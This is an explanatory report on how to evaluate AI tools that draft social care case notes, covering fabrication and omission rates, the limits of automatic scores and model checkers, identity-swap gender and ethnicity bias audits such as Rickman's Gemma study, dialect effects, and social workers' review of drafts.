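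A lenient rater who asked only whether each sentence had some basis in the conversation would pass all four and score the draft 100%. Fox and colleagues measured how much the rules matter by having one language model review the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 79% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A supplier's error rate is therefore almost meaningless without the instructions the raters followed.

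### Why automatic scores miss characterization

Suppliers can produce some scores without raters. The most familiar, word error rate, measures errors only in the transcript, so it doesn't show whether the summary changed the wording.

Text-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU do cover the summary. They count the words, or short runs of words, that it shares with a reference text, usually a note that a person wrote. But they can score an unfair description above a fair paraphrase. If the reference has "mother said she was tired", the unfair "mother presented as unmotivated" shares one word with it and scores about 0.22 out of 1 on the simplest version of ROUGE, while the fair "Mum reported feeling exhausted" shares none and scores 0. And if the unfair sentence is the only difference in a 300-word note, the overlap for the whole note is still about 99%.

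Newer measures such as BERTScore compare meanings by converting words into numbers that reflect how people use them in context. They can score "exhausted" as close to "tired". But they can also score "mother said she was tired" as close to "mother presented as unmotivated", since both describe a mother with little energy. The second phrase finds fault with her while the first reports how she feels, and a similarity score isn't designed to give that difference special weight. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* that all three measures mostly capture surface similarity and miss nuance and context.

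The reference note may also be wrong, and a draft that matched it perfectly would reproduce its errors. When Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and about 7 in the other.

### Measured rates of fabrication and omission

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of fabrication or omission for AI-drafted social care notes. According to Meers and colleagues, the evidence consists mostly of staff views, and much of the research comes from medicine. In Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice*, social workers describe errors they caught, including "gibberish" around names. Interviews like these can't establish how often errors happen.

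The best substitutes are studies of AI tools that write up medical consultations. Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare 450 AI notes, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of mostly mock GP consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians in California to rate draft notes from their own visits with real patients. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial products and used language models to find and check the errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a purchasing exercise in which 20 approved products wrote notes from the same two simulated recordings.

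| Study | Sample | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes | 29% of confirmed errors were additions | 15.4% of notes |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 products, two recordings | 9 of 20 products | 17 of 20 missed key mental health details at least once |

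The first two rows are closer than they look, because the 1.47% is a share of sentences. It equals 191 unsupported sentences in 450 notes, or about 42 per 100 notes. Published rates for medical summaries vary even more widely, from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Differences in what researchers count could explain much of that range.

Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of the fabrications as major, compared with 17% of the omissions, and concluded that fabrications are more likely to lead to harm. But omissions were much more common overall, so there were 286 major omissions and 84 major fabrications. An evaluator who looked only for fabrications would have missed about three quarters of the major errors.

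Omissions aren't the most common error in every study. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, reports 19 hallucinations and one omission. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* found no omissions when a model reworded finished psychiatric notes for patients, but did find misinterpretations, distorted content and statements attributed to the wrong person. Rewording a finished note requires less cutting than condensing an hour of talk.

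Each of the four studies in the table has a weakness that affects its rates. Asgari and her co-authors worked for Tortus, which makes a medical note-taking tool, and they tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. Taylor's physicians volunteered for the pilot in the summer of 2024 and usually rated each draft from memory a few hours after the visit. Someone who has forgotten a remark can't notice that it is missing, so the 18% rate is probably too low. In Ontario, the companies produced their notes unobserved, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the second-stage score and had no minimum score, so a product could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

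Fox and colleagues report the most current figures, from notes that the three products wrote in June and August 2026. They found at least one confirmed error in 31% of notes, or 25% after excluding invented identities and dates that a patient's record might have prevented.

#### What carries over to social care

The kinds of error found in AI-drafted medical notes very probably occur in case notes too. Fox and colleagues found notes that recorded a test as done when the doctor still had to arrange it, and a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note gave it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Some notes of telephone consultations included findings from a physical examination. In Ontario, products added anxiety that nobody had discussed. A case note could similarly record a parenting course that a father has agreed to attend as one he attended, or an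 uncle's conviction as the father's.

The error rates from medical consultations don't carry over to home visits, because a consultation often has two speakers and a fairly settled structure, while a home visit may involve a whole family and move between subjects. Medical errors are also easier to prove, since a dose is either right or wrong, while a description like "struggles to regulate her emotions" is always arguable. Under strict instructions, Fox and colleagues' models confirmed 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 6% of suspected omissions and under 5% of cases where the note seemed to state a plan or possibility as fact. A similarly strict audit of case notes could therefore dismiss most of the errors that matter and produce a misleadingly low error rate.

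### Using a language model as the checker

Comparing a draft with an hour of transcript takes a person a long time. A second language model can check the statements in a draft fairly well, but it is much less reliable at detecting omissions. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues made about 500 pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, and had a model judge both notes in each pair. Across eight designs, the model ranked the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. The checker the researchers use in their own commercial work did no better on omissions, at 52%.

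A likely reason is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, as human raters do. Two methods worked this way, but even the more sensitive one found only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Both had difficulty when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example under another heading.

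Evidence from social care is also discouraging. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could not correctly identify which case notes contained information about a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, people should list the facts that matter and the model should only look them up.

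#### Validating it against people

A council should test the checker on its own drafts before relying on it. Two raters mark 200 claims as supported or unsupported and settle their disagreements without seeing the checker's marks. Suppose they find 20 unsupported claims, and the checker flags 16 of these plus 9 of the 180 supported ones. It has caught 80% of the unsupported claims, and 64% of its flags are correct. With only 20 unsupported claims, though, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% runs from roughly 58% to 92%. The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by planting errors in accurate drafts. She should include every type of error in her scheme, because a checker that catches wrong dates may still miss shifted blame.

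The raters shouldn't work only from the model's flags. In Fox and colleagues' audit, one clinician upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and another upheld all 12 they saw. But the two also upheld all 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, which the researchers had mixed in without labels. The researchers acknowledge that the clinicians may have been inclined to accept whatever they were asked to check. Including some claims that nobody suspects would help reveal that tendency.

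#### Biases it may share with the drafter

The checker may share the drafting tool's biases, particularly if the same company trained both. If both models learned from professional reports that "struggles to regulate her emotions" is a normal way to write "shouted", the checker will accept the phrase as an accurate paraphrase. Both could also have learned the same stereotype about which parents drink.

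Using a checker from another company should help somewhat. The two model families in Fox and colleagues' audit agreed on 86% of suspected errors, but their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.44. In a sample of 115 notes, one flagged 55% and the other 28%. People can concentrate on the claims where two such models disagree. But agreement between them is weak evidence that a description is fair, because both may have learned from much the same text. How often both make the same mistake about a description seems to be unknown, so people also need to read a random sample of the claims that both models passed.

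### How many drafts to read

If the raters read 300 randomly chosen drafts and find no serious errors, the true share of drafts with a serious error could still be about 1%. At that rate, each draft would have a 0.99 chance of containing no serious error, and the chance that all 300 contained none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 1% is therefore about the highest rate compatible with the result.

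The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size when the sample has no errors. Here that gives 3/300, or 1%. A council that produces 2,000 drafts a week could therefore have 20 serious errors every week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 drafts without a serious error. If the raters find one serious error in 300, the rule no longer applies, and the limit rises to about 1.6%.

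The limit for each kind of document depends on how many of that kind the raters read. If only 30 of the 300 drafts were court reports, the true rate for court reports could be as high as 10%.

The rule also assumes that the sample is random and that the raters notice every serious error. If workers choose which drafts to hand over, the calculation is invalid. If the evaluator relied on a checker that catches only 37% of drafts with a serious omission, reading 300 drafts would be equivalent to reading about 111 perfectly, and the limit would be 2.7%.

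### Accurate sentences, unfair selection

Here is another invented draft of the visit to Ms Reed:

> Ms Reed said that she shouted at Noah on Monday. Her mother said that Ms Reed drinks too much. Ms Reed said that Noah's father put his hand round her throat on Saturday.

Every claim in this draft is in the source, and the draft attributes each one to the right speaker, so it scores 100% for faithfulness. It still makes Ms Reed look like a worse parent than she is, because it leaves out the road, the apology, the single glass of wine and everything she did to protect her son.

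The list of omissions would catch this draft, but not one that contained all nine facts, spent five sentences on the shouting and mentioned the assault briefly at the end. It would also miss anything that both the raters and the tool overlooked. For instance, the nine facts don't include the presence of Ms Reed's mother, who might be a source of support.

An evaluator can look for this kind of unfairness by giving one experienced worker the transcript and another the draft, then asking each to name the main risk to Noah and the next step. Two workers who both read the transcript will sometimes disagree too, so she also needs some of those pairs for comparison. If the transcript-and-draft pairs disagree clearly more often than the transcript-only pairs over a few dozen visits, the drafts are probably changing what readers conclude, even if every sentence is accurate.

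This comparison still can't show what the conversation left out. If the social worker asked Ms Reed only about problems, the transcript will contain little else, and it won't show what she would have said if asked how she keeps Noah safe.

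## Testing whether a tool describes different groups differently

A tool can describe two groups differently even if every draft is faithful to its source. For example, it might write "managing well" slightly more often about women than about men with the same needs. A worker who checks one draft at a time would not notice, because she never sees how the tool would have described the same person as a man. To make that comparison, an evaluator copies a source, changes only the person's group, runs both versions through the tool and compares the drafts. This is an identity-swap test, which researchers often call a counterfactual test.

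Comparing notes about real women with notes about real men would be quicker, but the results would be harder to interpret. Women who receive care in old age are more likely than men to be widowed and living alone, so their notes ought to differ. When the same case is drafted twice with only the gender swapped, the facts of the case can't explain a difference between the drafts.

### What counts as a difference

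The test rests on an idea called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. Software is fair to a person if it would have treated them the same way had they belonged to a different group and nothing else about them had changed. In symbols:

P(Ŷ_A←a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_A←a′ = y | A = a, X = x), for every y

A is the person's group, X is everything else in the source, and Ŷ is the output. The left side is the probability of output y when the person keeps their real group, a, and the right side is the probability of the same output when the evaluator switches the group to a′.

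This works well for a price or a risk score, but nobody expects two summaries to match word for word. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may describe the same woman differently on a second run. The evaluator should therefore also run some sources twice unchanged, to learn how much the drafts vary. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in AI triage for emergency departments, measured this variation because models can give different answers even on a setting meant to remove randomness.

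### The London School of Economics audit

The main example in social care is *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), for which Rickman, at the London School of Economics (LSE), ran an identity-swap test on real council records. Rickman took the "pen portraits", in which social workers describe a person's needs at an assessment, from the files of 3,046 older people in one London borough, written between 2010 and 2020. Of these portraits, 2,030 were at least 200 words long. Rickman then removed duplicates, portraits over 500 words, which were too long for the computer available, and portraits that would not make sense after a swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. After a final check, 617 people remained, 361 women and 256 men, with an average age of 82.5.

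Swapping gender with find-and-replace quickly causes errors. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example "her teacher was proud of her", where the first "her" has to become "his" and the second "him". Rickman instead had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rewrite each portrait. It first copied the text, which corrected typing errors, and then changed the gender, so that "Mrs Jones is an older lady" became "Mr Jones is an older gentleman". Rickman discarded any pair if the two versions had different numbers of sentences, or if a sentence's word count differed between them after excluding words like "man" and "woman".

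Four models then summarised both versions. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma both came out in 2024. The other two, Meta's BART and Google's T5, are smaller models from 2019 that Rickman included for comparison. Each model summarised each version six times, with length limits ranging from 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to no limit. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mentions 29,616 pairs, and news reports repeated the figure, but it is the number of individual summaries.

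#### Three ways to compare the summaries

Rickman first measured sentiment (how positive or negative the language was) with software that scores each sentence. Because such software can itself be biased, Rickman tried three scorers on the original portraits, where the two versions differed only in gender, and dropped one that scored the male and female versions differently. Of the other two, SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, and Regard, designed to detect prejudice against groups, gives a score between 0 and 1.

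To analyse the scores, Rickman used a mixed model, a statistical method for data that come in clusters. In simplified form:

score = portrait + summarising model + gender + (summarising model × gender) + length limit + error

The portrait term gives each person their own baseline, so that a bleak life story isn't mistaken for an effect of gender. The multiplied term lets the gap between men and women differ between summarising models.

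The second measure was themes. Rickman compiled lists of words about physical health, mental health and physical appearance, and a list of subjective words such as "dirty" and "rude", then counted how often each model used them for each gender. The third measure was the frequency of individual words. Rickman reported a difference in a word's frequency only if it passed two tests, one on the total counts and one that compared the counts within each portrait.

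### What the models wrote

Gemma described men and women differently, but Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. The table compares each model's summaries of the male versions with those of the female versions.

| Model | Sentences rated positive (SiEBERT) | Physical health words | Mental health words | Subjective words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 4.2 points fewer for men | 4.7% more for men | 8.1% more for men | Same |
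| Llama 3 | 0.6 points more | 0.6% fewer | 0.6% fewer | 1.3% fewer |
| BART | 0.9 points fewer | Same | 6.0% more | 5.7% more |
| T5 | 1.0 point more | 1.3% more | 3.3% fewer | 3.8% more |

Gemma's differences in sentiment, physical health and mental health were statistically significant but fairly small, as was BART's difference in subjective words. On Regard, the other sentiment scorer, Gemma's gap was only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 but still highly significant (p = 0.0001). With thousands of summaries, a test can detect a difference too small for any reader to notice, so an evaluator needs to report the size of a difference as well as its p-value.

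Gemma's summaries were more positive about women largely because they included less about the women's problems. An evaluator who looked only for negative language would have concluded that Gemma was biased against men. But adult care goes to people with needs, so a more negative summary may get someone more help.

The difference is clearer in individual words. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so "unable" appeared about 10 times per 100 summaries of men and about 7.5 times per 100 summaries of women. "Disabled" has the most lopsided ratio but appeared in very few summaries. Gemma produced six summaries from each portrait, so all 18 uses for men could have come from three portraits.

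Gemma used some words more for women than for men, including "despite", as in managing well despite an impairment, and "text". It used "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes" and a man's with the man himself. When a summary is limited to 50 tokens, opening with a phrase about the text leaves less room for the woman's diagnoses.

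#### The 84-year-old

Gemma summarised the same description of an 84-year-old living alone twice, once as Mr Smith and once as Mrs Smith. In the first summary, Mr Smith "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The second reads, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

The portrait may well support both descriptions, since someone with poor mobility can still wash and dress without help. A check against the source might therefore pass both. But a manager who read only the summaries would probably give Mr Smith priority, and could conclude that Mrs Smith doesn't qualify for care.

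In another pair, the man was treated in hospital after a fall for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's summary had only "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and compared them with the portraits to check whether Gemma and the other models had invented diagnoses for men or left them out for women. The models invented only 18 diagnoses, 11 for women and 7 for men, so omission explains most of Gemma's gap.

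Rickman picked these pairs as illustrations, and they are more striking than the averages. The two older models, BART and T5, also produced some striking pairs. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's. From another portrait, T5 wrote "He is fine" about the man and "She was dishevelled" about the woman. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 for men, too few for statistical significance. Rickman points out, however, that even one such sentence could change what a care professional does.

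### How far the result applies to councils today

After the study came out, Google said its teams would examine the findings, according to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. According to the same report, Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, and the third, already available by then, should perform better. This is a fair objection to applying the study's figures to Gemma today, but newer models aren't necessarily fairer. In Rickman's study, Gemma showed larger differences than models five years older.

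Rickman also tested models, not the products that councils buy. According to LSE, it was unclear which models councils were using. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that Magic Notes mostly ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o when Nesta assessed it in 2025, but also used Google's Gemini and other models, depending on the council. Gemma and Gemini are different models, although Google built Gemma with technology from Gemini. A product also adds its own prompts and templates, which could reduce a difference or create one. For instance, a template that starts with "Health conditions" would probably stop the model from opening with "The text describes", but the model could still soften what comes next.

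All the records came from one borough and concerned older people, 69% of them white British. The portraits were also much shorter than a full case file. Rickman sees no strong reason to expect length alone to change the pattern, but a model has to leave more out of a longer file, so it has more chances to omit different things for men and women.

Llama 3 produced the texts that the models summarised, which could have affected the comparison. More of the portraits were originally about women, so more of the male versions had gone through an extra round of rewriting, and any subtle changes this introduced could look like an effect of gender. This seems unlikely to explain much of Gemma's pattern, because T5 and BART summarised the same texts without producing it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using equal numbers of originals about men and women.

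#### Replications and newer models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the audit, or an identity-swap test of a drafting tool that councils use. Rickman made the code public and ran it on about 400 invented case notes. Gemma's output again mentioned health more for men, and Llama 3's again showed no significant difference. This second run makes a chance result less likely, but the same researcher did it with the same two models.

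Newer models have done fairly well on some general tests. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) presents questions in which only a person's sex, race or religion changes. GPT-5 gave the least biased answers, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. But answering these questions is a different task from deciding which of a woman's illnesses to leave out of a summary, so a good score is weak evidence of how fairly a model will summarize.

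Results from medicine are less reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests of emergency triage in which five commercial models changed their answers in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases when the patient's gender was swapped. Some of those answers might have changed on a second run even without the swap. The wide range still suggests that councils can't assume one model is fair because another is, as Rickman also found with Gemma and Llama 3.

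Councils don't seem to have run their own tests for differences between groups. The Newcastle City Council record for Magic Notes lists no comparison between groups. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils about AI transcription tools and called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch".

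### Counting the pairs

A council that runs its own test needs a way to tell a real difference from chance. In an invented example, an evaluator puts 1,000 swapped pairs through a tool and records which summaries contain the word "independent".

| | In the man's summary | Not in the man's summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the woman's summary | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| Not in the woman's summary | 30 | 710 | 740 |
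| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

In 910 pairs, the tool used the word for both people or for neither, so those pairs don't favour either gender. The evidence is in the other 90. If gender made no difference, they should split roughly 45 to 45, like 90 tosses of a coin. They actually split 60 to 30. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how surprising that is:

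(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

If gender made no difference, a value of 10 or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so the tool very probably uses "independent" more for women. The difference is 3 percentage points (26% for women and 23% for men), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 4.8. In a council that drafts summaries for 1,000 women a week, the tool would call about 30 more people independent than it would if the same summaries were about otherwise identical men.

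Pairing the summaries makes the test much more sensitive. If the evaluator had treated the 1,000 men and the 1,000 women as unrelated groups, the same 26% and 23% would have given a p-value of about 0.12, and she might have concluded that there was no difference.

#### Many pairs from one person

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 pairs came from 1,000 different people. An evaluator with only 100 sources could also get 1,000 pairs by running each source ten times. But if something in one person's source makes the tool write "independent" for the woman and not for the man, it may do so in all ten runs, and those ten pairs would then count as only one piece of evidence.

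In the worst case, the 60 pairs would all come from six people and the 30 from three. The split is then six people to three, which is no more surprising than six heads and three tails in nine coin tosses. The p-value rises from 0.002 to about 0.5.

Real data usually fall between these extremes. A common correction divides the test statistic by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per person and ρ measures how alike one person's pairs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten pairs per person and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the statistic drops from 10 to 2.7 and p is about 0.1.

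Another solution is to resample people instead of pairs. The evaluator draws people at random from her list, allowing repeats, until she has as many as she started with. She keeps each person's summaries together and recalculates the difference. She repeats the whole process 1,000 times to see how much the difference varies. In the appendices to a working-paper version of the audit, Rickman did this with the 617 portraits. On SiEBERT, Gemma's gap was significant at the 1% level in all 1,000 rounds, and on Regard it was significant at the 5% level in 962. The smaller gaps for BART and T5 were less stable and lost significance under another method that allows for clustering, but Gemma's gap remained significant. The tests on themes treated every word as a separate observation, so their p-values are less reliable than those for sentiment.

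Running each source several times is still useful for measuring the tool's random variation, but adding people does more to help the evaluator detect a difference between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference in the example, the evaluator would need about 780 different people. A council with 50 sources can detect only much larger differences, and shouldn't report a non-significant result as proof that its tool is fair.

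#### Testing many words

An evaluator who tests 2,000 words at the 5% level should expect about 100 of them to look biased by chance. Rickman corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit. With 2,000 tests, the limit is 0.05 × 1/2,000 for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/2,000 for the second smallest, and so on. The method accepts the largest p-value that is within its limit and every one ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted words to about 5%, but it may miss some real differences. A council can avoid most of this problem by choosing ten or so phrases before it runs the test, starting with the ones its own decision letters rely on.

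### Ethnicity

The same method can test for differences by ethnicity, though the swap is harder to make. The evaluator can replace "white British" with "Black Caribbean", or change the person's name. But a name may also suggest age, religion and social class, so a difference between two names isn't necessarily about ethnicity. *EQUITRIAGE* included a control for this, replacing the name Keisha with Aaliyah, both from its list of names for Black women, and changing nothing else. If two names from the same group produce drafts that differ as much as two names from different groups, the test hasn't detected an effect of ethnicity. Using several names for each group also makes the result depend less on any one of them.

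Other details in a case note can conflict with the new identity. Mr Smith may go to a particular church, speak Polish with his sister, or need an interpreter. If the evaluator keeps those details, the swapped note may make little sense, and if she changes them all, she is testing several things at once. Some of them, like the interpreter, should affect the draft. The safest option is to leave out such notes, as Rickman left out those about domestic violence, and to report that the test doesn't cover them. This is a serious limitation because ethnicity may matter most in those cases.

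Rickman's audit did not swap people's ethnicity. Adding each person's ethnicity to the statistical model hardly changed the results, but that shows only that ethnicity didn't account for the gender gap.

#### Child welfare notes

The best-known study of racial bias in software that reads child welfare notes is older than today's drafting tools. In *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (2023), Field and colleagues used real notes by American caseworkers to test software that predicted risk to children, software that picked out people's names, and software that worked out whom words like "she" referred to. They compared how well the software worked on notes about families of different races, rather than swapping identities.

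Field and colleagues found little evidence that risk prediction, which had attracted most of the criticism, made racial disparities worse. They found consistent racial unfairness in the software that identified names, and possible unfairness in the software that worked out whom pronouns referred to. A drafting tool has to do both tasks well. If it links "she" to the wrong person, it may attribute a grandmother's drinking to the mother, and if it does this more often with some families' names than with others, those families' notes will contain more errors.

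The result was consistent with earlier research. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021), which Field also worked on, concluded that researchers who looked for racial bias in language software had usually found it. Journals may be more willing to publish such findings than reports of no bias, so published research probably overstates how common bias is. Later research on case notes, including *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, cites the 2023 study, but nobody appears to have repeated it with the language models that now write the notes.

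*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes a later audit of scoring tools used by some North American agencies, which found that the tools used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict the risk of maltreatment. If a drafting tool called Black parents uncooperative more often than white parents who behaved the same way, that wording could lead a scoring tool of this kind to give Black families higher risk scores.

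### Disability and class

Removing a disability from a source usually changes the person's needs, so the drafts should differ. The evaluator can still test the parts of a draft that the disability shouldn't affect. She could take the source about Ms Hall's missed appointment and add that Ms Hall uses a wheelchair. If the tool then calls her "overwhelmed", or describes her children as her carers when the source mentions no such help, mentioning the wheelchair has changed how the tool describes her parenting.

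This doesn't work for someone whose disability affects how they speak, because no one can hold the conversation constant. Kingston, a London borough, evaluated Magic Notes and found limitations for people with low verbal skills or limited mental capacity, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Conversations with little detail or poor audio produced inaccurate transcripts. An evaluator can still count the errors in real drafts for these people and compare them with the errors in everyone else's drafts. If these people's drafts have more errors, she can't be sure how much of the gap is due to the tool and how much to harder conversations, but their records are worse either way.

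A tester can't change someone's social class by swapping a single word, because case notes convey it through job, address, education and type of tenancy. Some of these details are relevant to the decision. A housing officer needs to know that Ms Doyle rents from the council, but in a note about her child's asthma, a tester could change "council flat" to "own flat" without altering anything relevant to the child's health. Changing one such detail at a time shows which ones affect the tool's output.

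Tests of AI models' medical decisions suggest that testing for these differences is worthwhile. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who made 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases and gave them to nine models. The models' recommendations differed by race, income, housing status, and sexual or gender identity, without medical justification. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites another audit, which compared changes in priority with patients' outcomes. It found harmful changes when a note mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when the patient's race changed. Both audits found problems related to housing, even though their results on race differed, so a council that tested only for race and gender could miss a bias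 against the people its homelessness team serves.

A tool might treat women and men alike on average, and Black and white people alike on average, but still describe Black women less favourably than anyone else. To find this, the evaluator has to create a version of each source for all four combinations of race and gender and compare them, which needs a larger sample.

### Dialect

A speaker's dialect can affect a draft in two ways. The software may transcribe words incorrectly, which happens far more often with Black speakers than with white speakers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). The language model may also respond to the dialect itself, even if the transcript is perfect.

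The second, less obvious effect comes from dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Those models are now old, and deciding a verdict is very different from writing a case note. But the study shows that a tool might judge people by their dialect even if the evaluator has removed every name and every mention of ethnicity.

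To test a drafting tool, the evaluator needs the same conversation in two dialects, with matching lines such as "She don't come round no more" and "She doesn't come round any more". People who speak the first dialect should write and check that version, because an outsider may produce a caricature or change the meaning. Several speakers of each dialect then record that dialect's version, so that the result doesn't depend on one person's voice or microphone.

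The evaluator runs the recordings through the tool and compares the drafts. If the supplier lets her enter text directly, she repeats the test with corrected transcripts. If the difference disappears, speech recognition probably caused it, and better transcription could fix it. If the tool still writes "Ms Hall was evasive" for one dialect and "Ms Hall was unsure" for the other, the language model is responding to the dialect, which better transcription won't fix.

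## What social workers catch when they review drafts

Councils rely on the worker who approves a draft to keep these faults out of the file, an arrangement suppliers and officials call having a "human in the loop". The worker was at the visit, so she can compare a line like "Ms Hall was evasive" with what she remembers. But she may be reviewing the draft at the end of a long day with six other notes waiting. Most of the evidence on how well this review works in social care comes from a single set of interviews.

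### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the study, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. Its 39 interviews took place in 17 councils across England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a care law advice organisation. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that most of the interviews were with social workers who had used AI transcription tools. The team also interviewed managers who buy or evaluate the tools, so probably fewer than 39 people described drafts they had checked themselves.

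Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. According to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one could see four times as many people in a month, and another had stopped turning on a laptop at weekends. Bruff heard from people who were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. One used the time to message children about their day at school, when previously she had managed only the contact the law required. Some also felt that the drafts recorded things they would have forgotten.

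How social workers used the saved time depended on their employer. At one council, which had bought its tool to clear a backlog, social workers saw more people but still worked long hours. A manager elsewhere wanted to test whether staff could make two home visits a day instead of one. Careful checking of drafts has to come out of the same saved hours, so extra visits can leave less time for it.

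#### The errors they caught

Even the keenest users found errors. The most serious, and the study's best known, was a draft that indicated a client had suicidal thoughts when the client had "at no point" mentioned them. CARE describes false warnings of this kind in official records, but Bruff said the social worker removed this one during review, before the note reached the council's system.

Other drafts had garbled or wrong names, or included the weather and somebody's pets when the worker needed a record of how distressed a child was by her parents' arguments. The choice of template may explain some of the irrelevant detail. Stephen Morgan, the Dumfries and Galloway director, said Magic Notes includes the weather and the football when he picks the general meeting template but leaves them out when he picks the formal supervision template.

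Several workers also objected to the tone, finding the drafts academic, formal and less centred on the person than their own writing. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Some errors got past review. One interviewee had seen wrong names and a passage about a cat in a child's file, after someone failed to proofread the draft properly.

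#### Two minutes or an hour

Some social workers told the Institute that they checked drafts line by line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time. These checks took an hour according to CASCAIDr's summary, while Imogen Parker, the Institute's associate director, wrote in Global Government Forum that some social workers spent hours. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the case system. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, they could read only about 480 words in that time, which isn't enough to finish a long assessment.

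The researchers found little agreement about what a proper check involves. Some workers felt they hadn't had enough training to benefit from the tools. CASCAIDr reports that the Institute wants training on the particular risks of AI drafting, such as invented content and biased language, because general digital skills courses don't cover them. Rules also differ between councils. Some forbid the tools for statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity or safeguarding, while others allow all of these if the person consents and the worker reviews the draft. One team usually discussed how people used its tool and how much time it saved, and seldom whether the notes were any good.

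#### What the interviews can establish

The interviews show that these errors occur in real drafts and that social workers catch some and miss others. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the drafts and a social worker can describe only the errors she noticed. Someone who missed half the errors could say, as truthfully as someone who caught them all, that she had corrected every error she found.

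According to Bruff, nobody said that AI errors were getting through in their own work, but people were worried about the errors they saw in colleagues' records. Both could be true if the Institute happened to interview careful social workers. It seems more likely that some interviewees have errors in their own notes that only a colleague would spot.

### Why a wrong name is easier to catch than a tilt in tone

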